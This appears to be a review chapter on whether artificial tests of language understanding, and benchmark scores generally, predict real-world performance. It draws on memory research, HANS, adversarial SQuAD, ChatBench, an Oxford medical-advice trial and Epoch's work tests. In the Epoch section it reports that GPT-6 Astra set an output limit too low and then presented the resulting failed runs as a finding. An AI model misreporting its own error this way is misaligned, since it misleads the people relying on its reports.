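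Mook's best-known example is Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys. Harlow was testing the theory that infants love their mothers because their mothers feed them. He gave the monkeys two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in terry cloth. If the theory were right, the infants should have preferred the wire mother when only it gave milk, but they still spent most of their time clinging to the cloth one. No wild monkey faces this choice, and Harlow drew no conclusion about what wild monkeys would do.

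Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, argues that resemblance can make a test less informative. Suppose someone finds a road wet and wonders whether it rained or somebody washed the road. Wet streets in a nearby town closely resemble the road, but somebody may have washed those too. Wet leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree are much better evidence of rain, even though they have little in common with a road.

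The same reasoning applies to entailment. A system that gets ordinary items right may be drawing inferences, or it may be following a crude rule that usually gives the same answers. More ordinary items will not show which it is doing. A researcher needs items for which inference and the rule give different answers, and these may be rare or odd.

### The quarrel over everyday memory

In a 1978 address, Ulric Neisser made three complaints about laboratory research on memory, according to Kvavilashvili and Ellis. The research had produced few discoveries, and some of its firmest laws would be obvious to a kindergarten child. It had neglected questions that people care about, such as why they forget appointments. And, as he had argued in 1976, its findings might not hold in daily life. Ten years after the address, Neisser was much more generous, and wrote that laboratory research had been through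 a revolution of its own.

In a fierce reply, *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, Banaji and Crowder (1989) imagined an "everyday chemistry movement" whose members wanted to study rising dough and rusting armour instead of working with test tubes. They argued that natural methods do not guarantee general conclusions. Researchers would like both, but if only one is possible, Banaji and Crowder would accept contrived methods to get general conclusions. They charged that everyday memory research had given up control and gained little generality in return.

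One of Banaji and Crowder's examples is a psychologist who counted small events on a 47-day bicycle tour of Scandinavia, such as how many postcards his wife mailed. About three months later, she estimated the numbers better than people who had not been on the trip. Banaji and Crowder thought a simple laboratory experiment would have shown the same thing, with better controls.

Their example about emotion is more worrying because the natural method may have given the wrong answer. Psychologists who asked people about real events, such as a Christmas holiday, tended to find that people remember pleasant things better than unpleasant ones. Those who used laboratory material tended to find that people remember both better than neutral things. People may think back to a pleasant holiday more often, which would improve their memory of it regardless of any effect of the emotion itself. A researcher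 who meets them only after the holiday cannot control for how often they have thought about it.

Banaji and Crowder also gave examples of artificial experiments with general results. Alan Baddeley and colleagues had shown that people can hold fewer words in mind if the words take longer to say. Other researchers predicted from this that Welsh-speaking children would do worse than English-speaking ones on the digit-memory part of an IQ test, because Welsh digit names take longer to say. Their tests of schoolchildren confirmed the prediction.

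Stephen Ceci and Urie Bronfenbrenner replied in *On the demise of everyday memory* (1991) that chemicals are a poor model for people, who choose and change their surroundings. They agreed that science looks for constant mechanisms, but argued that the same mechanism may produce different behaviour in different settings, so both laboratory and everyday studies are needed to find out how behaviour varies. The memory researcher Endel Tulving called the dispute "little more than a tempest in the teapot".

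Kvavilashvili and Ellis think that Banaji and Crowder were attacking a position nobody held by 1989. Neisser had never asked psychologists to abandon laboratory experiments, only to study variables that matter outside the laboratory. That criticism seems fair, but it doesn't refute Banaji and Crowder's distinction between natural methods and general conclusions. Their Welsh example also shows that a claim that an artificial result is general needs to be tested, since the example is persuasive largely because somebody tested the children.

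### Looking for rare sentences in natural text

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, make a similar argument about language tests. They acknowledge that natural examples take less effort to create and are less likely to leave out something important. But for tasks that pair one text with another, such as entailment and reading comprehension, they write that there is often "no natural distribution that efficiently isolates the relevant task behaviors". Questions typed into a search engine are natural but limited by what users expect of it. Guessing missing words works with any text, but most of the difficulty may be in knowing facts, such as Elvis Presley's birthplace, rather than in handling language.

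Rarity is a further problem. Suppose a researcher wants to know how well a system copes with a construction that occurs in one item out of a thousand, and wants to see it fifty times:

- The expected number of occurrences in N items is N/1,000, so an average of fifty requires 50,000 items.
- Chance makes the actual number vary. With 50,000 items, the probability of getting at least fifty is only a little over one half. To be 95% sure, the researcher needs about 62,000.
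- Fifty occurrences still give only a rough score. If the system gets half of them right, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points.

If a construction appears in one of every thousand items, the 3,000 test items in RTE would contain about three examples. A system that failed on all of them would lose only a tenth of a percentage point overall, which nobody would notice. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand items are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but that detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. A researcher who writes the test sentences can produce a thousand examples of the construction in an afternoon.

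### Sentences that expose a rule

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, did this with a collection called HANS. They suspected that systems trained on MultiNLI, whose hypotheses crowdworkers had written on request, followed one or more of three rules. For each rule, the table gives an example that the rule gets wrong and the number of pairs in MultiNLI's training data that agree and conflict with it. The second and third rules are special cases of the first, so the counts overlap.

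| Rule: accept the hypothesis if... | Text and hypothesis | Pairs for | Pairs against |
|---|---|---|---|
| all its words appear in the text | The doctor was paid by the actor. The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| it is an unbroken stretch of the text | The doctor near the actor danced. The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| it is a complete grammatical unit of the text | If the artist slept, the actor ran. The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

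The first rule gives the right answer in 89% of the cases where it applies, so training puts little pressure on a system to learn anything better. Only 261 of MultiNLI's roughly 393,000 training pairs conflict with the rule, or about one in 1,500. About half of those 261 have a negation in the text but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and a system could handle them by learning another crude rule.

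For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates on which the rule gives the right answer and five on which it fails. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that combine sensibly, so that a system could not reject a hypothesis for being absurd. They also used only verbs that appear in MultiNLI at least 50 times in each construction needed.

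They then tested four systems trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, all of which had scored well on MultiNLI's own test. On HANS, the systems were nearly always right where the rules give the right answer, but in most cases scored below 10% where the rules fail. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the systems were not guessing in those cases, and their very low scores are more informative than scores near 50% would have been.

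The detailed results helped to locate the cause. BERT failed every item in which the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". But another researcher had found that the same version of BERT was good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. BERT apparently could make this distinction but had not learned from MultiNLI to use it for entailment. When McCoy and colleagues added examples like those in HANS to the training data, the failures became less severe, which supports this explanation.

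A weakness of HANS is that every hypothesis uses only words from its text, so a system that accepted any hypothesis when faced with strange sentences would score the same as one that relied on shared words. Some of the sentences are strange, such as "The judge by the actor stopped the banker," but the systems also failed on ordinary sentences like "The doctor was paid by the actor." McCoy and colleagues are right to describe the results only as consistent with the three rules.

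### One more sentence in the paragraph

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested whether systems that did well on SQuAD could tell a sentence that answers a question from one that merely shares its words. They added a misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph and left the question and the right answer unchanged. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", the method worked like this:

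1. A program changed key words in the question, so that the new sentence could not contradict the right answer. "ABC" became "NBC" and "domestic" became "foreign".
2. It picked a fake answer of roughly the right type, "Central Park".
3. It turned the result into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar, and others removed any sentence that was still ungrammatical or that conflicted with the right answer.

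This left up to five sentences per question. In the harsher version, Jia and Liang used the one that made the system's answer worst. In the milder version, they picked one at random. They ran both versions on 1,000 SQuAD questions, testing sixteen published systems and a group of crowdworkers, and combined the crowdworkers' answers by majority vote. The figures are F1 scores.

| | Original paragraph | One random sentence added | Most damaging sentence added |
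|---|---|---|---|
| Average of sixteen systems | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The last column overstates how easily people were misled, because it counts the worst of several attempts. If people make a careless mistake on 5% of questions, and their mistakes are independent, they will make at least one mistake in five attempts 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵), even if the extra sentences have no effect. The middle column gives a fairer comparison, in which people lost 3.4 points and the systems lost about 29.

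An irrelevant sentence, however odd, should make little difference to a system that finds answers by understanding the paragraph. Jia and Liang could therefore test for understanding by adding a remark about the NBC division of Central Park, even though nobody would end an encyclopedia paragraph that way. Natural text can also expose the weakness, since a genuine passage about Georgia's constitution misled keyword search in much the same way.

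### What became of these failures

Researchers soon began working on both weaknesses. A system trained on paragraphs with misleading sentences may learn only to recognise that kind of sentence. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) describes how later researchers therefore made the sentences more varied, or longer and more like the wrong options in real examinations. SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions were another response to systems' overconfidence.

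The scores from 2017 and 2019 come from systems that much stronger models have since replaced, and a leading model of 2026 is unlikely to confuse who had paid whom. But controlled tests kept finding failures in later models, such as GPT-4's sensitivity to the order of answer choices and o1's trouble with improbable messages. The method therefore remains useful, even though the weaknesses it finds may not last long.

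Some researchers used the method to build whole benchmarks, keeping only items that an existing model gets wrong. ANLI, the difficult entailment collection, is one example. Bowman and Dahl object that this guarantees the benchmark will be hard without ensuring that it is good. Suppose that model A gets 80% of a large pool of items right, and the benchmark keeps only the 20% it gets wrong. A then scores 0 on the benchmark. If model B also gets 80% of the pool right but makes its mistakes independently of A's, it will score about 80%, although it is no better than A. The filtering can also remove every example of a skill that A has mastered, in which case scores on the benchmark won't show whether a later model lacks that skill.

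Bowman and Dahl are also wary of items written by experts, at least as the main measure of progress. Experts tend to write about constructions they find interesting, which suits a diagnostic test like HANS but could skew a broad benchmark. They think a good benchmark has to include the full range of words and constructions that people use in the relevant setting. This is close to Brunswik's demand for representative situations, though they doubt that collecting natural examples is usually the way to meet it.

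### From one behaviour to understanding in general

Critics of benchmarks can accept much of this defence. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) recommends test suites and adversarial tests, in which researchers design items to examine particular behaviours. It also recommends benchmarks for concrete tasks in a stated context. It objects to treating a benchmark score as a measure of language understanding in general.

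GLUE is one of their main examples. They would expect the designers of a test of general understanding to choose tasks systematically or from a theory of what understanding involves. GLUE's designers instead chose from 30 proposals gathered in an informal survey of colleagues, and rejected some for practical reasons such as licensing or awkward formats. The tasks barely test how people use context to mean more than they say. Microsoft nevertheless announced in 2021 that its model's score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, "marks an important milestone toward general AI".

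Raji and colleagues do not think that adding more tasks would solve the problem, because every dataset is finite and reflects somebody's choices. Their argument is convincing for claims about language understanding in general, but less so for a bounded claim, such as that a system understands residential leases, because a researcher could define the set of leases, sample from it and estimate the uncertainty.

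The psychologists' defence applies to claims about a specified behaviour under specified conditions. HANS would be good evidence about how four systems treated shared words even if nobody wrote such sentences outside a test. It also counts against the broad claim that those systems had learned to judge entailment, because a large and systematic set of exceptions refutes a generalisation. Getting all 30,000 items right would prove much less, because a system could avoid the three bad rules that HANS tests and still follow another one.

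Jia and Liang's experiment measures how much a misleading sentence lowers systems' scores. How much this weakness matters in ordinary use also depends on how common such sentences are, which only a sample of real paragraphs can establish. If one paragraph in fifty contained such a sentence, the systems' average F1 would fall by only about 0.6 points, from 75.4 to 74.8. If half the paragraphs did, as might happen with search results that closely match a question but don't answer it, the average would fall to 61.

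The defence of artificial tests is also weaker for SNLI and SQuAD than for the tests that exposed their faults. Harlow and McCoy made their materials artificial on purpose, so that rival explanations would predict different results. SNLI and SQuAD are artificial only because researchers needed a great many items, and crowdworkers mostly decided what those items tested. The two datasets therefore lack both the control of an experiment and the naturalness of everyday language. By Banaji and Crowder's own standard, such contrived methods are worthwhile only if their results hold elsewhere.

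## Do benchmark scores predict performance on real tasks?

An artificial benchmark, like an admissions test made up of analogies, is still useful if its scores predict performance on realistic tasks. Checking this requires testing the same models on both the benchmark and a task people want done.

A benchmark may rank models correctly for real tasks but exaggerate the differences between them, or it may get the differences right but greatly overestimate how well every model does. The ranking is enough for someone choosing between two models, but a hospital deciding whether patients should use either of them needs to know how well the patients will fare.

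### Size as a hidden cause

Nearly any two tests will correlate across a wide range of language models, even if they measure different abilities, because larger models trained on more text do better at almost everything. Similarly, taller children in a primary school tend to read better because they are older, but within a single class height is a poor predictor of reading ability.

The correlation also depends on how much the models differ. Suppose a model's benchmark score and its result on a real task each equal its general strength plus a part specific to the benchmark or task, and these specific parts are independent, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between score and result is then the variance of general strength divided by the sum of that variance and 25.

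- Among models of very different strength, with a standard deviation of 15 points, it is 225 / 250 = 0.90.
- Among models of similar strength, with a standard deviation of 3 points, it is 9 / 34, or about 0.26.

Both cases use the same benchmark. Buyers usually choose among a few leading models, so the lower figure applies better to them, but researchers often study models that range from tiny to large.

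### Four chat models and 160 benchmarks

The most direct comparison of benchmark scores with people's opinions is *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested four versions of Meta's Llama 2 chat model, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, on prompts meant to resemble those of ordinary users, such as how to make minestrone soup, or how to reword "I need you to stop parking in my space" more kindly. For each of 11,291 single prompts and 2,081 longer conversations, at least three people compared Llama's replies with those of GPT-3.5 and marked their preference on a seven-point scale. The researchers then correlated the average ratings with the models' scores on 160 benchmarks, some of which were parts of larger collections.

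Most of the benchmarks correlated strongly with the ratings.

| Relation to human ratings | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Among the strongest | Parts of MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), including nutrition, sociology and moral scenarios; HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues); ARC (school science); Natural Questions; TriviaQA |
| Weak or absent | OpenBookQA (elementary science); COPA (causes and effects); SIQA (social situations); most of SciBench (university science); ETHOS (hate speech) |

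The naturalness of a benchmark's questions does not explain how well its scores predicted performance on real tasks. Natural Questions, which uses questions from people using a search engine, is among the best predictors, but so is TriviaQA, whose question writers knew the answers. SIQA predicted badly even though it asks about everyday social situations.

Ratings for some kinds of conversation were also harder to predict. Ratings for language assistance, such as rewording the message about parking, were unrelated to most benchmarks. This gap is serious because people often ask chatbots to improve their writing. Ratings for safety and for resisting attempts to provoke harmful or dishonest replies tended to fall as benchmark scores rose. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break rules against such replies more easily, or that the safety tests may be poor.

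The study's main weakness is that it used only four models, all from one family and differing mainly in size, so any two measures that improve with size will correlate. Four models can also be ranked in only 24 orders, so if 160 benchmarks ranked them at random, about seven would match the human ranking exactly.

The researchers found that three underlying dimensions accounted for all of the correlations, and they interpreted the largest as general ability. But four models could not have produced more than three dimensions, because calculating a correlation removes the average of the four scores and leaves only three independent differences between them.

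Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to predict the ratings from about 150 benchmark scores. They fitted a formula to three of the models and applied it to the fourth. The predictions were generally close, though the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from so small a sample. The formula may have succeeded because the benchmark scores roughly reflected the fourth model's size. A stricter test would compare the formula's predictions with predictions based on size alone.

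### Training every model for the same test

When many more models are compared, benchmarks often disagree with each other. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, including RTE. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.51, which means that two benchmarks agreed on the order of about three in four pairs of models on average. Agreement was only slightly higher between pairs of language-understanding benchmarks, with an average τ of 0.52.

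The researchers suspected that some models had seen more training data resembling a given benchmark than others had, because developers train on different data. They therefore trained a separate copy of each of the 61 models on examples from each of the 24 benchmarks before testing it on that benchmark, which produced 1,464 trained models.

| Average agreement (τ) between | Models as released | After training for the test |
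|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) and the other benchmarks | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| Perplexity and the benchmarks | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Perplexity and RTE | 0.39 | 0.59 |

A τ of 0.74 means agreement on about 87% of pairs of models. Agreement also improved for perplexity, which Zhang and colleagues measured on newly collected text from Wikipedia, scientific papers and a question-and-answer site. Next-word prediction and entailment, two very different tests, therefore ranked models more similarly once all the models had been trained for each test. This fits Anthropic's figures, in which perplexity was a poor guide to models that had received different later training.

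The results are good evidence that an ordinary benchmark score mixes a model's general ability with its preparation for that test. They are weaker evidence that scores carry over to real tasks, because most of the 24 benchmarks are multiple-choice tests and none is work that someone needed done. Size may again explain much of the agreement. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and a single dimension accounted for 69% of the variation in their scores before the extra training and 85% after it. Both before and after, this dimension closely followed the amount of computation used in the models' original training.

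Comparing models after equal preparation is also less relevant to most users, who open a chatbot and get the model as its developer released it. If the developer has prepared it well for letters and badly for contracts, that difference matters to them. The comparison is more useful to a company that plans to train a model on its own documents and may want to know which model will be best afterwards.

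### Separating ability from size and test effects

Psychologists usually use latent factor analysis to infer a few abilities from people's scores on many tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that this method goes wrong with language models' benchmark scores because it ignores model size. The strongest "ability" it finds largely reflects the number of parameters. Methods based on scaling laws, which predict performance from size, ignore measurement error, so they treat the quirks of particular benchmarks as part of a model's ability.

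Kearns's *structured capabilities model* combines the two approaches. In a simplified form with one ability, it has two steps:

1. Ability = what the model's size predicts + how far this model departs from that prediction.
2. Score on a test = the effect of ability on that test + measurement error.

Suppose two models of the same size take five mathematics tests. If one leads by about 6 points on all five, the most likely explanation is that it is better at mathematics. If it leads by 30 points on one test and is level on the others, the lead more likely comes from something about that test, such as questions that appeared in the model's training data. The average lead is 6 points in both cases, so the average would not distinguish them.

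Kearns fitted the model to results from a public leaderboard of open language models. It described the data more compactly than ordinary factor analysis and removed the dominant factor that had been a proxy for the language models' size. It also predicted scores on held-out tasks better than a method based on scaling laws.

The method can remove errors only if they differ between tests. If every test is multiple-choice and a model is good at eliminating options, this skill will raise all its scores and be counted as ability. Size is also an incomplete guide to the ability of recent models, because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without making it larger, and developers often keep the number of parameters secret. The predictions concerned other benchmark tasks, so researchers would still have to compare the estimated abilities with results on real work.

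### What happens when a person uses the model

On a benchmark, the model receives the whole question and answers it alone, but in ordinary use a person decides what to tell the model and how to interpret its reply. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) isolated this difference in *ChatBench* by using the same 396 MMLU questions, on mathematics, physics and moral judgement, to compare a person alone, a model alone, and a person who could chat with the model. The models were GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The people were crowdworkers, who earned a small bonus for each correct answer to make them care about it as someone with a real question would.

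A model tested alone is usually required to answer with a single letter. Its accuracy under this rule differed from the accuracy of people using the same model by an average of 21 percentage points. When the model could answer freely, the difference fell to 10 points. So about half of the difference came from the single-letter rule, an artificial requirement that benchmark designers could easily drop.

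GPT-4o answered the mathematics questions better alone than people did with its help, partly because people left out information that the benchmark would have supplied. Llama showed no such drop on mathematics, because it made more mistakes and people sometimes noticed them. GPT-4o's lead therefore shrank from 25 points when the models worked alone to 9 points when people used them from the start, and to 5 when people first tried the question themselves. The benchmark still identified the better model, but a buyer who relied on it would have greatly overestimated the benefit of choosing that model.

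The model's scores were also poor predictors of which questions people would get right when using it. Across questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy alone and the accuracy of people using it was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculated that it would have been about 0.9 if adding a person had made no difference. A formula that used both the model's accuracy and people's unaided accuracy raised the correlation only to between 0.55 and 0.63.

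### Medical advice for the public

ChatBench's users were still answering exam questions. For Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, researchers at Oxford asked people to make a decision that patients face at home, whether their symptoms need treatment and how urgently. The trial worked as follows:

1. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, which ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance.
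2. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that each scenario might indicate.
3. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines or trusted websites.
4. Participants read up to two scenarios each, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

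They also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using any of these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Better than people using the models | No significant difference from people using the models |

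The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people who used a model. A hospital that saw only the first three rows might reasonably have expected the people who used a model to do better.

In the transcripts, information was lost in both directions between people and the models. The models' replies included a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because people had not described all the symptoms. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete. People then failed to pick out the good suggestions. The models' replies contained an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were relevant, and the conditions people finally listed were relevant only slightly more often. Some errors came from the models. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words,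 but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The scoring method may have inflated the drop in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and people named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list had more chances to be correct. Choosing a course of action does not have this problem, because everyone had to pick one of five options. The drop was smaller on that task, and it was not statistically significant for Llama 3.

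Bean and colleagues then tested whether a standard benchmark would have predicted the failure. They selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams. The models usually passed, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users answered the matching scenario correctly. Across scenarios, the two sets of scores were largely unrelated. Part of this weak relation is noise, because some comparisons use very few questions (only six for tinnitus). The result also concerns which scenarios people found difficult, so it does not show that MedQA would rank the models wrongly.

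Replacing the people with a language model that played the patient did not solve the problem. These simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, more often than real people did, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario they were either always right or always wrong. ChatBench suggests that training on real conversations could improve such simulations. When Chang and colleagues trained their simulated user this way, the correlation between its accuracy and real users' accuracy on new questions rose by more than 0.2.

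The participants in the Oxford trial were not ill, and the models tested date from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking about missing symptoms, but a higher score on MedQA would be little evidence of that, because its questions already include the information needed to answer them.

### Tests based on paid work

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). For each task, graders used a list of requirements that set out the standards they would apply to an employee. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

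A score of 65% does not mean that a model could do 65% of the work, because every one of those results would have needed revision if an employee had submitted it, and the unmet requirements may have been the hard ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer, and it then reported this as a finding about the models. A supervisor would have had to find the mistake before using anything in the report. The models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, which are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks.

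The two October leaders were also close on Epoch's Capabilities Index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Fable 5.1 164. For these two models, the index therefore roughly matched the results on the work.

This agreement is weak evidence, because Epoch's test involves few tasks. If the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference over 11 tasks has a standard error of 25 / √11, or about 7.5 points. The two models could therefore tie at 65% even if their true difference were 10 points or more in either direction.

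In November, Epoch tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, newer versions of both leaders. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the employee standard. The index compares models with one another, so the model with the highest score may still not do a particular job well enough.

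*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test of professional work, in which the research firm SemiAnalysis used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although it did badly at software engineering. The overall ranking could therefore mislead a buyer who wanted a model to write software, because the mix of tasks matters in a realistic test just as it does in an ordinary benchmark.

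This weakness was partly foreseeable from benchmark scores for separate fields, but not from the overall index. Lee had found that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Fable 5.1 on mathematics but lower on software engineering, 164 to 167. GDPx found the weakness in the next version of Astra, also in software engineering. This is only one case, and the models had changed in the meantime, but it suggests that someone choosing a model to write software should look at the software score first.

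### Fodor's case against benchmarks, and later results

In February 2025, Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, argued that benchmark scores are unfit to measure how competent a model is in general. He gave three main reasons:

- *Over-fitting.* Benchmark questions get into training data, and developers make choices that raise the scores. GPT-4 answered 65% of one benchmark's published physics questions correctly, but only 26% of newly generated ones.
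- *Relevance.* Designers rarely show that a high score goes with success at anything people need. In one set of interviews with 19 people who had used benchmarks to choose or develop models, most found it hard to relate the questions to real tasks.
- *Generalisation.* Small changes to a problem can defeat a model that seems to have mastered it. The accuracy of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell by 17 points when researchers added irrelevant information to arithmetic problems.

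Later evidence supports much of Fodor's first reason. Zhang and colleagues found that equal preparation made rankings agree, which shows that preparation for particular tests affects scores. But their result also shows that researchers can reduce this problem, which Fodor treats as inherent in benchmarking. The Oxford trial supports his point about relevance, while the human ratings of the Llama models are weak evidence against it.

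Fodor went further and doubted that reasoning models had escaped these problems. He thought they were probably imitating reasoning steps from their training data. He was also suspicious of the high scores OpenAI's o3 had achieved on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult new mathematics problems, because OpenAI had helped fund the benchmark and held some of the solutions. The answers were also numbers, so a model could be marked correct without having reasoned correctly. He argued that even if new problems required insight from people, a machine might be able to solve them without it.

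Fodor was right in 2025 that FrontierMath's designers had not shown that it measured mathematical ability in machines, but rising scores on it have since accompanied a real increase in that ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier and has helped to solve long-open problems in mathematics. The score alone would not meet Fodor's objection. The work on open problems is stronger evidence and does meet it, because nobody could have leaked the solutions beforehand and a proof fails if its steps are wrong.

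Progress on paid work has been slower. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web applications, and human judges compare each result with a professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index was first published, and that Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. This sixfold increase strongly suggests that models had improved at more than benchmarks, although a client would probably still have rejected Claude Fable 5's work on more than five projects in six.

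Even these projects are simpler than most jobs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests. They expected models to become more useful as their scores improved, but found the tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that a model could do a whole job. An employee often has to find out what a client wants before starting, whereas a test usually supplies the instructions.

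Fodor's warning therefore holds up better for how well models perform than for whether they improve. He wrote that nobody should assume a rise in scores would bring "an equivalently large and robust improvement in generalised capabilities". For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on some of the hardest mathematics problems set for machines, but OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and it met only 65% of Epoch's requirements for office work.

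The remaining weaknesses may also be harder for a conventional benchmark to detect. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 an expert at many tasks and well behind people at parts of others, but writes that the gaps no longer come from simple errors or invented facts. A program can detect a false date in an answer more easily than it can detect that a chart is too crowded for a reader to see the main point, as was the case with one that Fable 5.1 drew for Epoch.

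## What would an ecologically valid test of language understanding require?

A scoring program may miss that a chart is too crowded, but the person who needed the chart will notice. De Vries and colleagues would involve such people from the start. They wrote about programs that people instruct in ordinary language to get something done, such as booking a flight or querying a database, and they proposed four steps:

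1. Find a group of people who need help with a task and would be better served by such a program than by what they use now.
2. Record these people doing the task with a "wizard", a hidden human operator who plays the part of the program and turns each request into something a computer can carry out.
3. Train a model on the recordings to do what the wizard did.
4. Let people from the same group use the model, and compare their satisfaction with it to their satisfaction with the alternatives.

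The operator should ideally stay hidden because people adjust their language to the listener. De Vries and colleagues did not insist on this, since they doubted that anyone in 2020 would mistake a slow human for a machine. The third step matters less now that general models can attempt most tasks without special training, but the other steps are still a good way to find out what to test.

They then described five common departures from this procedure.

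| Departure | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic language | A program generates the questions in CFQ. One asks whether a man's sibling married one person, influenced three people who worked on a film, and influenced somebody else. | Few people would ask such a question, or follow it at first reading |
| Artificial task | In GuessWhat, a player finds a hidden object in a picture by asking yes/no questions | Nobody needs a program for this outside the game |
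| Wrong participants | For Spider, 11 computer science students wrote questions about 200 databases without wanting the answers | Some questions read like translated database commands |
| Scripts | In MultiWOZ, a script tells people to try two nights if they cannot book a hotel for three | People copy the script's wording, and no search takes more than two attempts |
| Single turns | In Natural Questions, each user asks one question | Nobody can follow up or correct a misunderstanding |

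The last departure can make a benchmark unrealistic even if it avoids the other four. In 2006 Núria Bertomeu and colleagues analysed conversations in which people questioned a database, and found that 36% of the questions depended on context. In an earlier study of a simulated sales assistant, a customer asked for the largest disk under $40,000 and then typed only "The largest under $50 000?" Users wrote such fragments even when researchers had told them to make every request complete. Bertomeu's sample is too small for the 36% to be a general estimate, but a test made up of self-contained questions clearly leaves out a common kind.

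Researchers who followed something like the full procedure usually collected only tens or hundreds of utterances because the work was so expensive. Companies have far more in their logs but rarely publish them, partly to protect customers' privacy. De Vries and colleagues therefore suggest starting with small, realistic test sets and continuing to train on less natural data. This compromise is sensible because a test needs far fewer examples than training does. However, their procedure measures whether people are satisfied with a program, and people can be satisfied with an answer that is based on a misunderstanding.

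### Games with a goal

In *Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding*, Schlangen starts from the behaviour that shows understanding and imagines someone assembling furniture with a household robot. Asked to fetch a box cutter from a drawer in the next room, the robot goes to look, then calls back to ask which drawer, because the cutter is not in the one with the tools. Going to look shows some understanding, and asking a sensible question when the instruction proves insufficient shows more. Later the robot learns the word "torx" for a type of screwdriver, and it should be able to use the word from then on.

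This robot would be useful, but it would be a poor test of language understanding because it could fail a task on account of its hands. Schlangen instead proposes *dialogue games*, which are constructed activities with a clear beginning and end, in which players try to reach a set goal mainly by producing and understanding language. The definition is broad enough to include booking a train ticket.

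Designers have to argue that a game tests particular abilities. According to Schlangen, players need knowledge of the language, the world, the present situation, the conversation so far, and what the participants believe and want. They also have to interpret language as it arrives, check that they understand each other, learn as they go, and connect words with objects and gestures. If a game makes one of these especially hard, researchers have some idea of what a low score means.

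Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into *clembench*, a benchmark with five games. The table draws on their paper and on the project's website, which links the games to abilities.

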